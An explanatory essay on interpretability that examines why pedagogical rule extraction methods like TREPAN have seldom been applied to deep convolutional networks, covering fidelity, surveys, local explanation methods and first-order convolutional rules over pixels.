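# Why black-box rule extraction has seldom been applied to deep convolutional networks

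## Rule extraction and convolutional networks

Rule extraction methods turn a trained neural network into something a person can read, usually a list of if-then rules or a decision tree, that gives the same answers as the network on most inputs. A decision tree is a branching series of tests in which every branch ends in a label. A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the result on. Training sets the weights from examples.

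Researchers developed most of the early rule extraction methods in the late 1980s and the 1990s for small networks whose inputs came from the columns of a table, such as a patient's age, a vote in Congress, or a letter of DNA. One kind, pedagogical rule extraction, treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on many inputs, records the labels, and fits a readable model, called the surrogate, to those inputs and labels. Researchers have seldom applied it to deep convolutional networks, which classify images, although these networks seem an obvious target because they are accurate and very hard to read.

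Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined rule extraction as using a trained network and its training data to produce a comprehensible description that "closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". Later reviewers repeat this definition. Craven gave several reasons for wanting such a description. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system will want to know how it reaches its decisions. A scientist may find a previously unnoticed relationship in the data by reading the rules. Someone affected by a single decision may want an explanation of that case only, and an engineer who can see which inputs matter can design better inputs.

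A network's weights are hard to interpret. Even the networks of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands of them, and the effect of one input usually depends on the values of others. The hidden units (those between input and output) do not reliably represent anything a person would recognise either. Craven explains that a meaningful property is often spread over many hidden units, each of which also helps represent other properties.

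Craven argues that on some problems networks predict better than decision trees learned directly from the data, and that rule extraction is worth the trouble on those problems. On others, anyone who wants a readable model could fit a tree to the original data and skip the network.

### A network with three inputs

Suppose a lender has trained a network to approve or refuse loans from three yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant has a job, has debts, and owns a home. The network is a single unit that adds 2 for a job and 2 for a home, subtracts 2 for debts, and approves when the total exceeds 1. A pedagogical method has no access to those numbers and can only run the network on the eight possible applicants.

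| Job | Debts | Home | Network's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

A tree that tests one input at a time can reproduce this table exactly. It first tests for debts. An applicant without debts needs a job or a home to be approved, and one with debts needs both. The tree has five tests because it has to check job and home separately on each side of the first branch.

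A single equivalent test can replace the five-test tree: approve when at least two of the three conditions "has a job", "has no debts" and "owns a home" hold. Conditions like these are called literals, and a rule that fires when at least M of its N literals hold is an M-of-N rule.

Eight queries were enough because three yes-or-no inputs have only eight possible combinations. With 64 such inputs there are about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, too many to query, so a practical method has to choose which ones to use. Craven considered labelling every possible input and training an ordinary tree learner on the results, but decided against it for this reason.

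### Three classes of method

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, introduced the classification that researchers still use, which groups methods by how much of the network's interior they rely on.

*Decompositional* methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit from the weights on its incoming connections, then combine those rules to describe the whole network. For the lender's network, such a method would use the weights to find which combinations of inputs push the total over 1. In a larger network, it might find that the output is on when either of two hidden units is on, and that the first of these is on when inputs 1 and 2 both are. Craven points out that these methods assume each unit is either on or off. Hidden units in trained networks often take values in between, and the rule set tends to grow with the number of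 units even if the function the network computes is no more complicated.

*Pedagogical* methods relate inputs directly to outputs, and *eclectic* methods mix the two approaches. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) describes an eclectic method in which a genetic algorithm clusters the values of the hidden units and the rules connect the inputs to those clusters.

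The definition of pedagogical rule extraction is a little loose. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) classifies validity interval analysis as pedagogical. This method, from *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995), checks a proposed rule by propagating ranges of values through the network's layers. Its rules map inputs directly to outputs, but applying it requires the network's weights. It therefore does not qualify under the stricter definition, which allows the extractor only inputs and labels.

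### Accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the true label. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate gives the same label as the network. Zhou writes the two side by side, with h for the true labelling, f_N for the network and f_R for the rules:

- fidelity = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x))
- accuracy = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ h(x))

The formulas differ only in the term on the right of the inequality, but this is enough for the two goals to conflict. Suppose that applicants with a job, debts and a home in fact tend to default, so that the last row of the lender's table is a mistake. If the eight cases are equally common, the two-of-three rule has a fidelity of 100% but an accuracy of only 87.5%, because it copies the network's error. A rule that approves anyone without debts who has a job or a home is right in all eight cases but matches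 the network in only seven, because it corrects that error.

Zhou's solution is to separate two purposes that earlier work had conflated. Someone who uses the network only to obtain a good, readable classifier should judge the rules by accuracy and ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network should judge them by fidelity and ignore accuracy, since rules that are more accurate than the network misdescribe it. Explaining an existing image classifier serves the second purpose, so fidelity matters most.

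Comprehensibility, meaning how easily a person can read and follow the surrogate, is much harder to measure. In practice, researchers use size, such as the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Craven admits that size is a proxy, but argues that people find simpler descriptions easier to understand, other things being equal. Andrews and colleagues also used a fourth criterion, consistency, which Zhou explains as agreement between the rules extracted from different training sessions.

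### How TREPAN works

Many methods before 1994 treated extraction as a search, listing candidate rules and testing each against the network. The list can be impractically long, because n yes-or-no inputs allow 3^n possible conjunctions, since each input can appear as it stands, appear negated, or be absent. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed treating extraction as a learning problem instead, with the network supplying the labels.

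TREPAN, the tree-building successor to that method, is the best-known pedagogical algorithm. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes it in full, and Craven's thesis adds several refinements.

TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the network's training examples with the labels the network assigns them. It then uses the network as an "oracle" that labels any input the algorithm constructs.

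**Order of growth.** The tree starts as a single leaf. Most tree learners finish one branch before going on to the next, but TREPAN always expands the node where it stands to gain the most fidelity. It scores each node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that half of all inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.05. A node with only 60% agreement that a tenth of the inputs reach scores 0.04, so it has to wait. This ordering means that a user who stops the process early still has a tree that covers the common cases.

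At each node, TREPAN searches for the test that best separates the network's labels. The 1995 paper scores candidate tests by gain ratio, while the thesis uses information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the label, measured in bits. The search starts with the best single condition and tries to extend it into an M-of-N test. Each step adds a literal and either keeps M the same or raises it by one.

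In the lender's network, the search starts with four approvals and four refusals, which is one bit of uncertainty. Testing for debts splits the cases into two groups, each with a three-to-one majority, and gains 0.19 bits. Testing for a job or a home gains the same amount, so the choice of first test is arbitrary. Adding "has a job" and raising M to two gives the test "no debts and a job", which raises the gain to 0.31 bits. Adding "owns a home" and keeping M at two gives the two-of-three test, which separates all the approvals from the refusals and gains the full bit. TREPAN would stop there with a tree of one node.

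An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples to work with at each deeper level of the tree. One of the data sets in the 1995 paper covers 303 heart patients, and four rounds of even splits would leave about 19 of them at each node, which is a poor basis for choosing the next test. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by constructing new inputs and using the network to label them. In the 1995 experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs, real and constructed combined, before choosing each test.

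An input constructed for a node must satisfy every condition on the path from the root to that node. If the path requires "no debts", TREPAN fixes that value and draws the others at random, using training-data frequencies for yes-or-no features and a smoothed density estimate for continuous ones.

An M-of-N test on the path takes more care because an input can satisfy it in several ways. In Craven's example, x1 is uniform between 0 and 1, x2 is true half the time, and the path requires x1 > 0.4 together with at least one of "x1 < 0.6" and "x2 is true". Given x1 > 0.4, the two options have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN therefore picks one at odds of two to three, imposes it, and samples the values that are still undetermined. To keep this step fast, TREPAN doesn't allow the same feature in two M-of-N tests on one path, since finding a valid input could otherwise become a hard logic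 problem.

Each feature has its own distribution, so the draws largely ignore how features vary together, which matters a good deal if the features are neighbouring pixels. Craven's later version partly addresses this by re-estimating the distributions from the training examples that reach a node, if the new distributions differ significantly from those higher up the tree.

TREPAN makes a node a leaf when it is very likely that nearly all inputs reaching it receive the same label. Specifically, the probability that the majority label's share is below 1 − ε must be less than δ. Craven shows that this takes z²(1 − ε)/ε inputs, all with the same label, where z is the cut-off on the normal curve that corresponds to δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, as in the 1995 paper, that is 52 inputs. The user also limits the tree's size, according to how much they are prepared to read. Craven and Shavlik set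 the limit at 15 internal nodes, and Craven raised it to 31 in the thesis.

### What the experiments covered

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), recognising protein-coding regions of DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. Each network had either no hidden units or one hidden layer of 5, 10, 20 or 40 units, chosen by cross-validation. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from the data.

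| Problem | Features | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 57 | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 64 | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 15 | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The results support Craven's reply to the sceptic. On all four problems, the extracted tree was more accurate than the tree C4.5 learned from the raw data. The difference was nearly eleven points for heart disease and was statistically significant on all the problems except promoters.

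The fidelity figures need more caution, because two models that are both usually right will usually agree, whether or not one imitates the other. On the protein-coding problem, a network that is right 94.1% of the time and a C4.5 tree that is right 90.3% of the time must agree on at least 84.4% of cases. TREPAN's 92.4% fidelity is higher, but Craven and Shavlik did not report how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks, so we cannot tell from the table how much of TREPAN's agreement came from querying.

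In the thesis, Craven ran a larger set of tests, with at least 10,000 inputs considered at each node. Fidelity on six classification problems ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. The protein-coding networks had 64 inputs, 40 hidden units and one output, for a total of 105 units and 2,641 parameters. The largest system, which diagnosed faults in telephone lines, combined twenty networks with about 940 units and 10,800 parameters in total. TREPAN reached 89.3% fidelity on it. Combining the votes of twenty networks caused no special difficulty because TREPAN does not use the internal structure of the system it imitates.

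The abstract of the 1995 paper states that TREPAN "scales well to large networks and problems with high-dimensional input spaces". Judging by the paper, this meant networks with 40 hidden units and problems with 64 features. The claim was reasonable by the standards of competing methods at the time. A search through every conjunction of 64 yes-or-no features would face about 3.4 × 10^30 candidates, while TREPAN produced a ten-node tree for that problem. But Craven acknowledged that his experiments tested scalability only indirectly, by including some problems with many possible inputs. He did not hold a problem fixed and increase the number of features to see where the method failed.

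A deeper network makes each query slower but does not otherwise change the extraction algorithm. Hailesilassie recommended pedagogical methods for deep networks for this reason, arguing that the number of hidden layers does not affect them. He is right about depth, but input size is a separate issue, because TREPAN has to choose its tests from among the input features, and an image has a great many of them.

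### Convolutional networks

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue.

A convolutional network (CNN) processes this grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights, say three pixels by three. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products, and repeats this across the image. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, which shows how strongly each patch matched the filter. If the left column of the filter holds −1s, the middle column 0s and the right column 1s, the map has high values wherever a dark area meets a bright one on its right.

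A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects the same edge anywhere in the image. Sharing also reduces the number of weights. A three-by-three filter on a colour image needs 27 weights, while a unit connected to every value of a 224×224 colour image would need 150,528.

A layer has many filters that produce many feature maps, which the next layer's filters take as input. Between these layers, pooling shrinks the maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. This discards some detail about position, so small shifts of an object tend to change the result less. After several rounds of filtering and pooling, a unit can respond to a large part of the image and to fairly complicated patterns in it. The last few layers are usually dense, meaning that every unit is connected to every value in the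 previous layer. They turn the final maps into one score per class, and the highest-scoring class is the network's label.

A pedagogical method uses only the pixel values that go into the network and the label that comes out, with no access to the filters or feature maps. In the most direct application of TREPAN, each pixel value is a feature. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has grey images of 28×28 pixels, or 784 features. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32×32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 features. A colour image of 224×224 pixels, a common size for networks that classify ordinary photographs, has 150,528. That is 2,352 times as many as the 64 features of the protein-coding problem, which has the most features of any problem in the 1995 paper.

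## How rarely it has been tried on convolutional networks, and what was done instead

Whether anyone has applied pedagogical rule extraction to a convolutional network depends on what counts as an attempt. Many researchers have explained image classifiers by altering pictures and watching how the output changes, and all of that work would qualify under a loose definition. A strict definition has four conditions: the network is convolutional, the method that builds the surrogate uses only the network's inputs and outputs, the surrogate is a set of rules or a tree that a person can read, and it covers the network's behaviour on all inputs (researchers call such an explanation global).

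Several well-known methods come close to black-box rule extraction from convolutional networks. Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a soft decision tree to imitate a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. Each node of a soft tree weighs all the pixels together and sends the image down both branches with different probabilities, so no node's condition is short enough to write as a rule. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a systematic review by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), nevertheless classes this tree as pedagogical, which correctly describes how it treats the network, because the tree learns only from the network's outputs.

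*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen) extracted readable rules from networks with many layers, but its method is decompositional and works through the hidden units one layer at a time. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) extracted logical rules from a convolutional network, but the conditions in those rules refer to filters inside the network, and the paper describes its method as mostly decompositional. LIME, a popular method described below, only needs to query the network, but it explains one image at a time.

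In the clearest case that meets all four conditions, Burkhardt and colleagues ran a black-box rule learner on a convolutional network only as a baseline for their own method, which uses the network's internals.

| Method | Covers all inputs | Uses only inputs and outputs | Readable rules or tree | Imitates a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | yes | yes | yes | no |
| DeepRED | yes | no | yes | no |
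| ERIC | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Soft decision tree | yes | yes | in part | yes |
| LIME | no | yes | weights instead of rules | yes |
| Burkhardt and colleagues' comparison | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"Seldom" is therefore accurate and "never" would be wrong.

### What the surveys record

Hailesilassie listed fourteen extraction algorithms in 2016, six of them pedagogical. According to his summary, all six had been tested only on standard multilayer perceptrons, networks made entirely of dense layers. One of these perceptrons, used to test BIO-RE, had four inputs, six hidden units and three outputs. He remarks that the developers of KDRuleEx did not report the architecture at all, so that entry looks like an assumption. DeepRED was the only algorithm on the list aimed at a deep network. Hailesilassie recommended pedagogical methods for deep networks based on how the methods work, without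 experimental support.

Two years later, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) tabulated the field's main methods by what they explain and what data they take. The numbers of entries for two of its categories are very uneven.

| What the method explains | Methods listed | Tables only | Images only | Text only | Any data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
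| The whole model | 22 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A single prediction | 7 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Eight of the 22 whole-model methods extract trees or rules from neural networks, and all eight take tabular data. The exception among the 22 is PALM, which accepts any data. It uses a tree to divide the data into groups and a separate model to handle each group. Those models can be as complicated as the user likes, so only part of a PALM surrogate is readable. Guidotti and colleagues listed only the main references and could have missed an obscure paper on images, but a few omissions are unlikely to explain a pattern this consistent.

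El Mekkaoui and colleagues searched the major academic databases without a date limit and worked through earlier surveys. They ended with 89 papers and 81 distinct methods, 78 of them global, the earliest from 1988. Most of the methods were for networks with no more than three hidden layers. The number of papers was high in the 1990s, then fell, and has risen again in recent years. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest the fall may reflect a general loss of interest in neural networks.

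The review's selection criteria limit what we can learn from it about images. It leaves convolutional networks to future work and excludes papers that apply an existing method without proposing a new one. A paper that only applied TREPAN to an image classifier would therefore not be among the 89 included.

The review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues lists four desirable properties, taken from Thrun: a method should work with any architecture, make no assumptions about training, and produce rules that are both correct descriptions of the network and compact. They conclude that black-box surrogates are "the most appropriate to use with deep neural networks". Such surrogates have the first two properties by design. Only experiments can show whether their rules are correct and compact, and the conclusion does not rest on an experiment with image classifiers. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also warn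 that surrogates are approximations and may describe the network inaccurately or incompletely. Two reviews, seven years apart, thus recommended black-box methods for deep networks mainly because nothing in a deep network's structure rules them out.

A more recent and much broader survey, *Symbols and Neurons* by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews symbolic explanation in deep learning from January 2017 to June 2025. It divides the work into extracting symbolic knowledge from networks, injecting it into them, and building hybrids of networks and symbolic systems, and it criticizes the literature for mixing these without a unifying view. Pedagogical extraction, once almost the only method available to someone who could not look inside the network, is now a subdivision of the first category.

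### A field already short of users

Well before deep convolutional networks became popular in the years after 2012, Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote in *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* that nearly a decade of active research on rule extraction had not had the impact it should have. They thought extracting readable descriptions mattered more than ever, and that the methods could still have a large effect if researchers addressed several issues they commonly overlooked.

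Eleven years later, Diederich, Tickle and Geva (2010) made much the same complaint in *Quo Vadis?*. Diederich and Tickle had helped to write the 1995 survey that classified the field. The three cited significant applications, but data-mining software generally did not include rule extraction, and they thought a commercial breakthrough might still be some time away. The obstacles they named were a lack of evaluation techniques in experiments and of larger benchmark data sets. They saw promise in making extraction interactive for the user and assessing it with methods borrowed from information retrieval.

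These two papers described the problems in 1999 and 2010, so convolutional networks cannot have caused them. The papers suggest a more ordinary reason for part of the gap. A researcher with a new image classifier in 2013 would probably have found no rule extractor in the software they used, and no large benchmark showing how such methods behave with thousands of inputs. The method might therefore have gone untried even if it was workable and useful.

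### Old methods under new names

The vocabulary has also changed, which makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Guidotti and colleagues use "reverse engineering" to mean querying a model and fitting a readable one to its outputs, and they call a method "generalizable" where older writers would have said "pedagogical". Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, call the same procedure "surrogate model fitting", and El Mekkaoui and colleagues speak of "proxy" methods. The most common of the newer terms, "model-agnostic", describes any method that works with every kind of classifier because it treats the classifier as a black box.

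Relevant work is most likely to be overlooked when it is called "distillation", which means training one model (the student) on the output probabilities of another. Probabilities give the student more information than labels alone, because they distinguish a digit that the network classifies as a 7 with 55% confidence from one it classifies as a 7 with 99%. When the student is a decision tree, distillation is very close to what TREPAN does. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list three distillation methods among the pedagogical ones, including Frosst and Hinton's, and a search for "rule extraction" alone could easily miss them.

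Renaming does not explain most of the gap, though. Guidotti and colleagues sorted methods by what they do rather than by name, and still found none that gives a global tree or rule set specifically for images. Burkart and Huber cover surrogates under the new name, but their survey concentrates on tabular data.

### Explaining one picture at a time

Most researchers who worked on images asked the narrower question of why a network gave a particular label to a particular picture. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier, meant to tell wolves from husky dogs, that recognised wolves solely by the snow in the background. A researcher can discover this by seeing which part of the image produced the label in a few pictures, without needing a description of the whole network.

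LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses only queries to find the part of a picture that most influenced the network's classification. It cuts the picture into patches of similar colour and makes many variants, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It then runs the network on each variant and records the probability of the class in question. It fits a linear model that gives each patch a weight, counting variants close to the original more heavily, and presents the patches with the largest weights as the explanation.

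Suppose the picture has only two patches that matter, the animal's face and the snow. With both visible, the network gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90. Hiding the face lowers this to 0.85, hiding the snow to 0.20, and hiding both to 0.15. A linear model fits these four numbers exactly, with a weight of 0.05 for the face and 0.70 for the snow. A person reading those weights would see at once that something was wrong with the classifier.

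Like TREPAN, LIME learns from the network's outputs on inputs it constructs, so its success with image classifiers is evidence that querying a convolutional network is not in itself an obstacle. Unlike a global method over pixels, LIME uses patches as features, so a picture might have a few dozen features instead of thousands, and its model only has to match the network near one picture.

Those two simplifications also make it hard to get a global rule set from LIME. Each patch exists only in its own picture. "Patch 12 is visible" may refer to snow in one photograph and to an ear in the next, so the weights from different pictures cannot be added up into a rule about wolves. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe one attempt to give a wider view by choosing representative examples and explaining each separately. The user then has to work out what the explanations have in common.

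Saliency maps explain a single prediction with a heat map laid over the image. A simple version works backwards through the network from output to input to measure how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for a class. Grad-CAM, another well-known version, weights each feature map in a late convolutional layer by its influence on the class score, then adds the maps up to show roughly which parts of the image support that class. Both need access to the network's weights, so neither is a black-box method.

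All four of the image-only methods for single predictions in Guidotti and colleagues' table produce saliency maps. According to *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), almost all recent surveys of explainable AI focus mainly on these maps. They have remained prominent because they take little computation and a person can understand one at a glance, without reading conditions about individual pixels.

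However, a saliency map leaves out much of what a rule contains. If it highlights a wheel and a window in a picture of a car, the network might need both, or either might be enough. In the lender's example, "a job or a home" and "a job and a home" are different policies, but a heat map over the application form could look the same for both. El Mekkaoui and colleagues observe that most attribution methods do not establish how the important features relate to one another. Saliency maps nonetheless drew much of the attention that rule extraction might have received.

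### Looking inside, or starting with a readable model

Some researchers wanted global, logical descriptions of convolutional networks, and most of them examined the network's internals to get them. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that some methods treat any model as a black box, but leave them out of their review because such methods "by nature cannot decompose neural networks". They wanted to know which filters matter and how the filters combine, which cannot be determined from inputs and labels alone. They do not claim that anyone had tried black-box methods on images and failed.

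Craven wanted rules for doctors and scientists, who did not need to know about the hidden units. Newer work is often meant for engineers who want to repair the network. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* mentions the possibility of debugging a network by modifying the concepts that researchers have identified inside it. A black-box rule such as "if there is snow, then wolf" would reveal the fault in the husky classifier, but not which part of the network to change.

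The older aim of rule extraction had less to do with understanding networks than the name suggests. In *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, Löfström and Johansson (2005) assume a data miner who needs a transparent model for some business task and can either learn it directly from the data or train an opaque model first and extract rules from that. They built many pairs of models on public data sets and found that a few characteristics of a data set were enough to predict which route would give the more accurate transparent model. The network here is a means of producing better rules, and the data miner can discard it once the rules exist. This is the first of the two purposes that Zhou separated, and it carries over badly to images, because hardly anyone would expect to replace a good image classifier with a small tree over pixels.

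Others gave up on explaining finished networks. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should use models that are readable from the start for high-stakes decisions. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%, and the person relying on it may not know which cases those are. If it agreed on every case, it could replace the network. On this view, the imperfect fidelity of TREPAN's trees is a reason not to rely on them for high-stakes decisions.

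Her argument is strongest where a readable model can match the network's accuracy, which is much more plausible for a table of loan applications than for photographs. For images, the readable models are usually still networks, but with a part that people can inspect. Townsend and colleagues describe one by Chen and colleagues that learns to recognise typical components, so that a label can be explained in the form "wing and beak, therefore bird". They also object that restricting what a network can learn may make it harder to discover anything new from it. These designs also have to be chosen before training, so they don't help someone who already has an ordinary network and wants to know what it does.

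### Telling "too hard" from "not wanted"

The change of aims is well documented, but it doesn't show whether pedagogical extraction would have worked on images if more people had tried it. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because people tend to stop wanting what they expect to fail. Löfström and Johansson's data miner, for example, would accept an accurate small tree for photographs but doesn't ask for one because he doubts that it exists.

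Researchers kept developing rule methods for tabular data, so a general loss of interest in rules does not explain why they seldom applied them to convolutional networks. Guidotti and colleagues list eight methods that learn readable rules or trees directly from data rather than by imitating a model, six of them from 2015 and 2016, when deep learning was already dominant. These methods did not need to imitate or query a network, yet all eight take tabular data. This suggests that the difficulty lies more in combining rules with pixels than in treating the network as a black box. It does not show whether the rules would have been inaccurate or merely useless to a reader.

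Some researchers have extracted rules from networks with large inputs. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018) describes a method for text, where the inputs are words. It first calculates how important each input is to the trained network, uses these scores to simplify the inputs, and only then fits if-then-else rules. The rules reproduced the predictions of a four-class news classifier with an F-score of 0.80 out of 1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. According to Townsend and colleagues, Bologna and Fossati extracted rules from convolutional networks in two stages. One set of rules covers the dense layers and does the classifying. The other extends back to the input and is used only for explanation, and the reason given is the complexity of using individual neurons as conditions.

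In both cases, researchers who wanted rules avoided applying a rule learner directly to the raw inputs, as one would expect if this were hard. But these are only two cases, and both methods used information from inside the network, so neither tests the pedagogical approach itself. The lack of published failures is even weaker evidence, because researchers seldom write up an experiment that produced an unreadable tree.

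A direct test would not be hard to design. One could take the handwritten digits at 7×7, 14×14 and 28×28 pixels (49, 196 and 784 inputs), train a convolutional network at each size, and run the same extractor on all three with the same number of queries. Craven's experiments included no such comparison. If fidelity fell steeply or the trees became unmanageably large as the number of pixels increased, difficulty would be enough to explain why extraction has seldom been tried on these networks. If neither happened, neglect would be the better explanation. Repeating the test with patches or named concepts instead of pixels, with the same networks and number of queries, would show how much of any difficulty came from using pixels as the literals.

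Measuring the rules' fidelity and size would still not show whether anyone could use them. One could test this by giving some people the extracted rules and others saliency maps, then asking both groups to predict the network's label on new pictures. If the rules copied the network well but left their readers no better at predicting its labels, they would have failed at their purpose, and researchers would have had good reason not to want them.

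## Rules whose conditions are pixels

The usual explanation for the gap is that nobody could read the rules. *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues, 2021) says that researchers don't typically use rules for images because individual pixels are not easily interpretable.

1. A pedagogical method has access only to what goes into the network and what comes out, so the literals in its rules have to be the network's inputs.
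2. The inputs of an image classifier are pixels.
3. A single pixel means nothing by itself.
4. Therefore a rule about pixels explains nothing, however short it is and however closely it matches the network.

If this is right, a better extractor would not help, because even a five-literal rule with perfect fidelity would consist of conditions on pixels.

### What a single pixel can mean

A rule learned from a table of patient data might read "if diastolic blood pressure is above 100 and cholesterol is high, then there is a risk of stroke". Fürnkranz (2024) reports learned rules for brain ischaemia that use age, diastolic blood pressure and cholesterol in lecture slides on interpretable rule learning. A doctor can check such a rule against medical knowledge because "diastolic blood pressure" refers to the same quantity in every patient.

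The corresponding rule for a photograph might read "if the pixel in row 112, column 80 is bright and the pixel in row 40, column 199 is dark, then dog". The first pixel may fall on fur in one photograph and on a sofa in the next. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) makes the same point with a dog classifier. A correlation between one pixel's colour and the label "dog" would be hard to interpret and could easily be a statistical artefact or a flaw in the training data.

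Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) come close to demonstrating the argument's conclusion experimentally in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*. They trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in 16×16-pixel black-and-white images, with 98.74% accuracy. Every unit in the network was either on or off, so they could use its weights to convert it exactly into a logical circuit. They then searched the circuit for the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine the network's label for a given image.

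For one image of a 0, three white pixels were enough to guarantee that the network would label it 0, whatever the values of the other 253 pixels. This gives a rule with three literals that holds for all 2^253 images it covers. Shi and colleagues filled in the remaining pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network still labelled it 0. The rule predicts that label but does not explain why those three pixels should indicate a 0.

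However, the rule looks arbitrary because the network's behaviour is arbitrary, so the rule does expose a fault. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network had learned only which pixels best separate the two digits in the training images, not the conceptual difference between them.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found something similar in photographs. Using convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they repeatedly masked the pixels in each picture that mattered least to the network's prediction, until only 5% were left, or about 51 of 1,024. One network classified 92.5% of the pictures correctly, both whole and masked. Four people who tried to label masked versions of 100 pictures were right 19.2% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

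Carter and colleagues argue that a faithful method should report such pixels even if they look like nonsense, since a method biased towards what people expect could mislead them about the network. Each of their pixel sets applies to one picture and one network, so the sets are not global rules. When one network's remnants were given to a second network of the same design, it labelled only 25.8% of them correctly. Still, the sets show that "explains nothing" is too strong, because a pixel rule can correctly identify what the network depends on even if it gives no reason that a person would recognise. An engineer checking a classifier may want that information.

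How meaningful a pixel is also depends on how the images are framed. In the digit images, the middle pixels tend to fall in the hole of a 0 and on the stroke of a 1. Shi and colleagues found that the middle pixels were somewhat more likely to be white when their network output "1", and that for most pixels, turning the pixel white could change the label in only one direction. A literal about the centre of such an image therefore roughly means "the middle is filled in". It doesn't mean this in photographs where a dog can be anywhere.

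### A pattern that can appear anywhere

A pattern's position causes problems even for readers willing to read rules about pixels. Suppose a network outputs "yes" whenever a 28×28 black-and-white image contains a short vertical bar, defined as a 3×3 block with a white middle column and black outer columns.

An ordinary rule, which logicians call propositional, has literals that refer to fixed pixels, such as "the pixel in row 5, column 7 is white". Nine such literals describe the bar in one place. But the block's top left corner can be in any of 26 rows and 26 columns, so a rule that covers every position needs 676 alternatives of nine literals each, or 6,084 literals. The list doesn't show that all 676 alternatives describe the same bar.

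A rule with a variable for position needs only nine literals. It reads: there is a row r and a column c such that

- (r, c+1), (r+1, c+1) and (r+2, c+1) are white, and
- (r, c), (r+1, c), (r+2, c), (r, c+2), (r+1, c+2) and (r+2, c+2) are black.

In an image of 224×224 pixels, the propositional list would grow to 49,284 alternatives, while the rule with variables would still have nine literals.

### First-order convolutional rules

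Burkhardt and colleagues gave rules of this kind a formal definition. They start from the k-term DNF, a list of k alternatives that are each a conjunction of literals, and replace the fixed pixels with variables. For a filter with a cells, a k-term first-order convolutional rule has the form

∃x₁, …, xₐ : P⁽¹⁾(x₁, …, xₐ) ∨ … ∨ P⁽ᵏ⁾(x₁, …, xₐ).

Each variable stands for one cell of the filter, and each predicate P⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for one alternative. A predicate is a set of pixel sequences of length a. The printed definition requires only that the pixels in a sequence be adjacent in the filter's layout. The paper's example adds the literals. For a 3×3 filter with cells numbered row by row, the first predicate requires x₆ to be white and x₈ to be black, and the second requires x₉ to be white.

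A look-up table assigns a pixel to each variable according to the filter's position. At position t, it maps x₁ to p_t, x₂ to p_{t+1}, and so on. Burkhardt and colleagues give this mapping for a single row of pixels and note that the indices need adjusting for two dimensions. In an image 28 pixels wide, a 3×3 filter at position t would take its first row from p_t to p_{t+2}, its second from p_{t+28} to p_{t+30}, and its third from p_{t+56} to p_{t+58}. Moving the filter changes the table but not the rule, so the vertical bar needs only one predicate, in which x₂, x₅ and x₈ are white and the other six variables are black.

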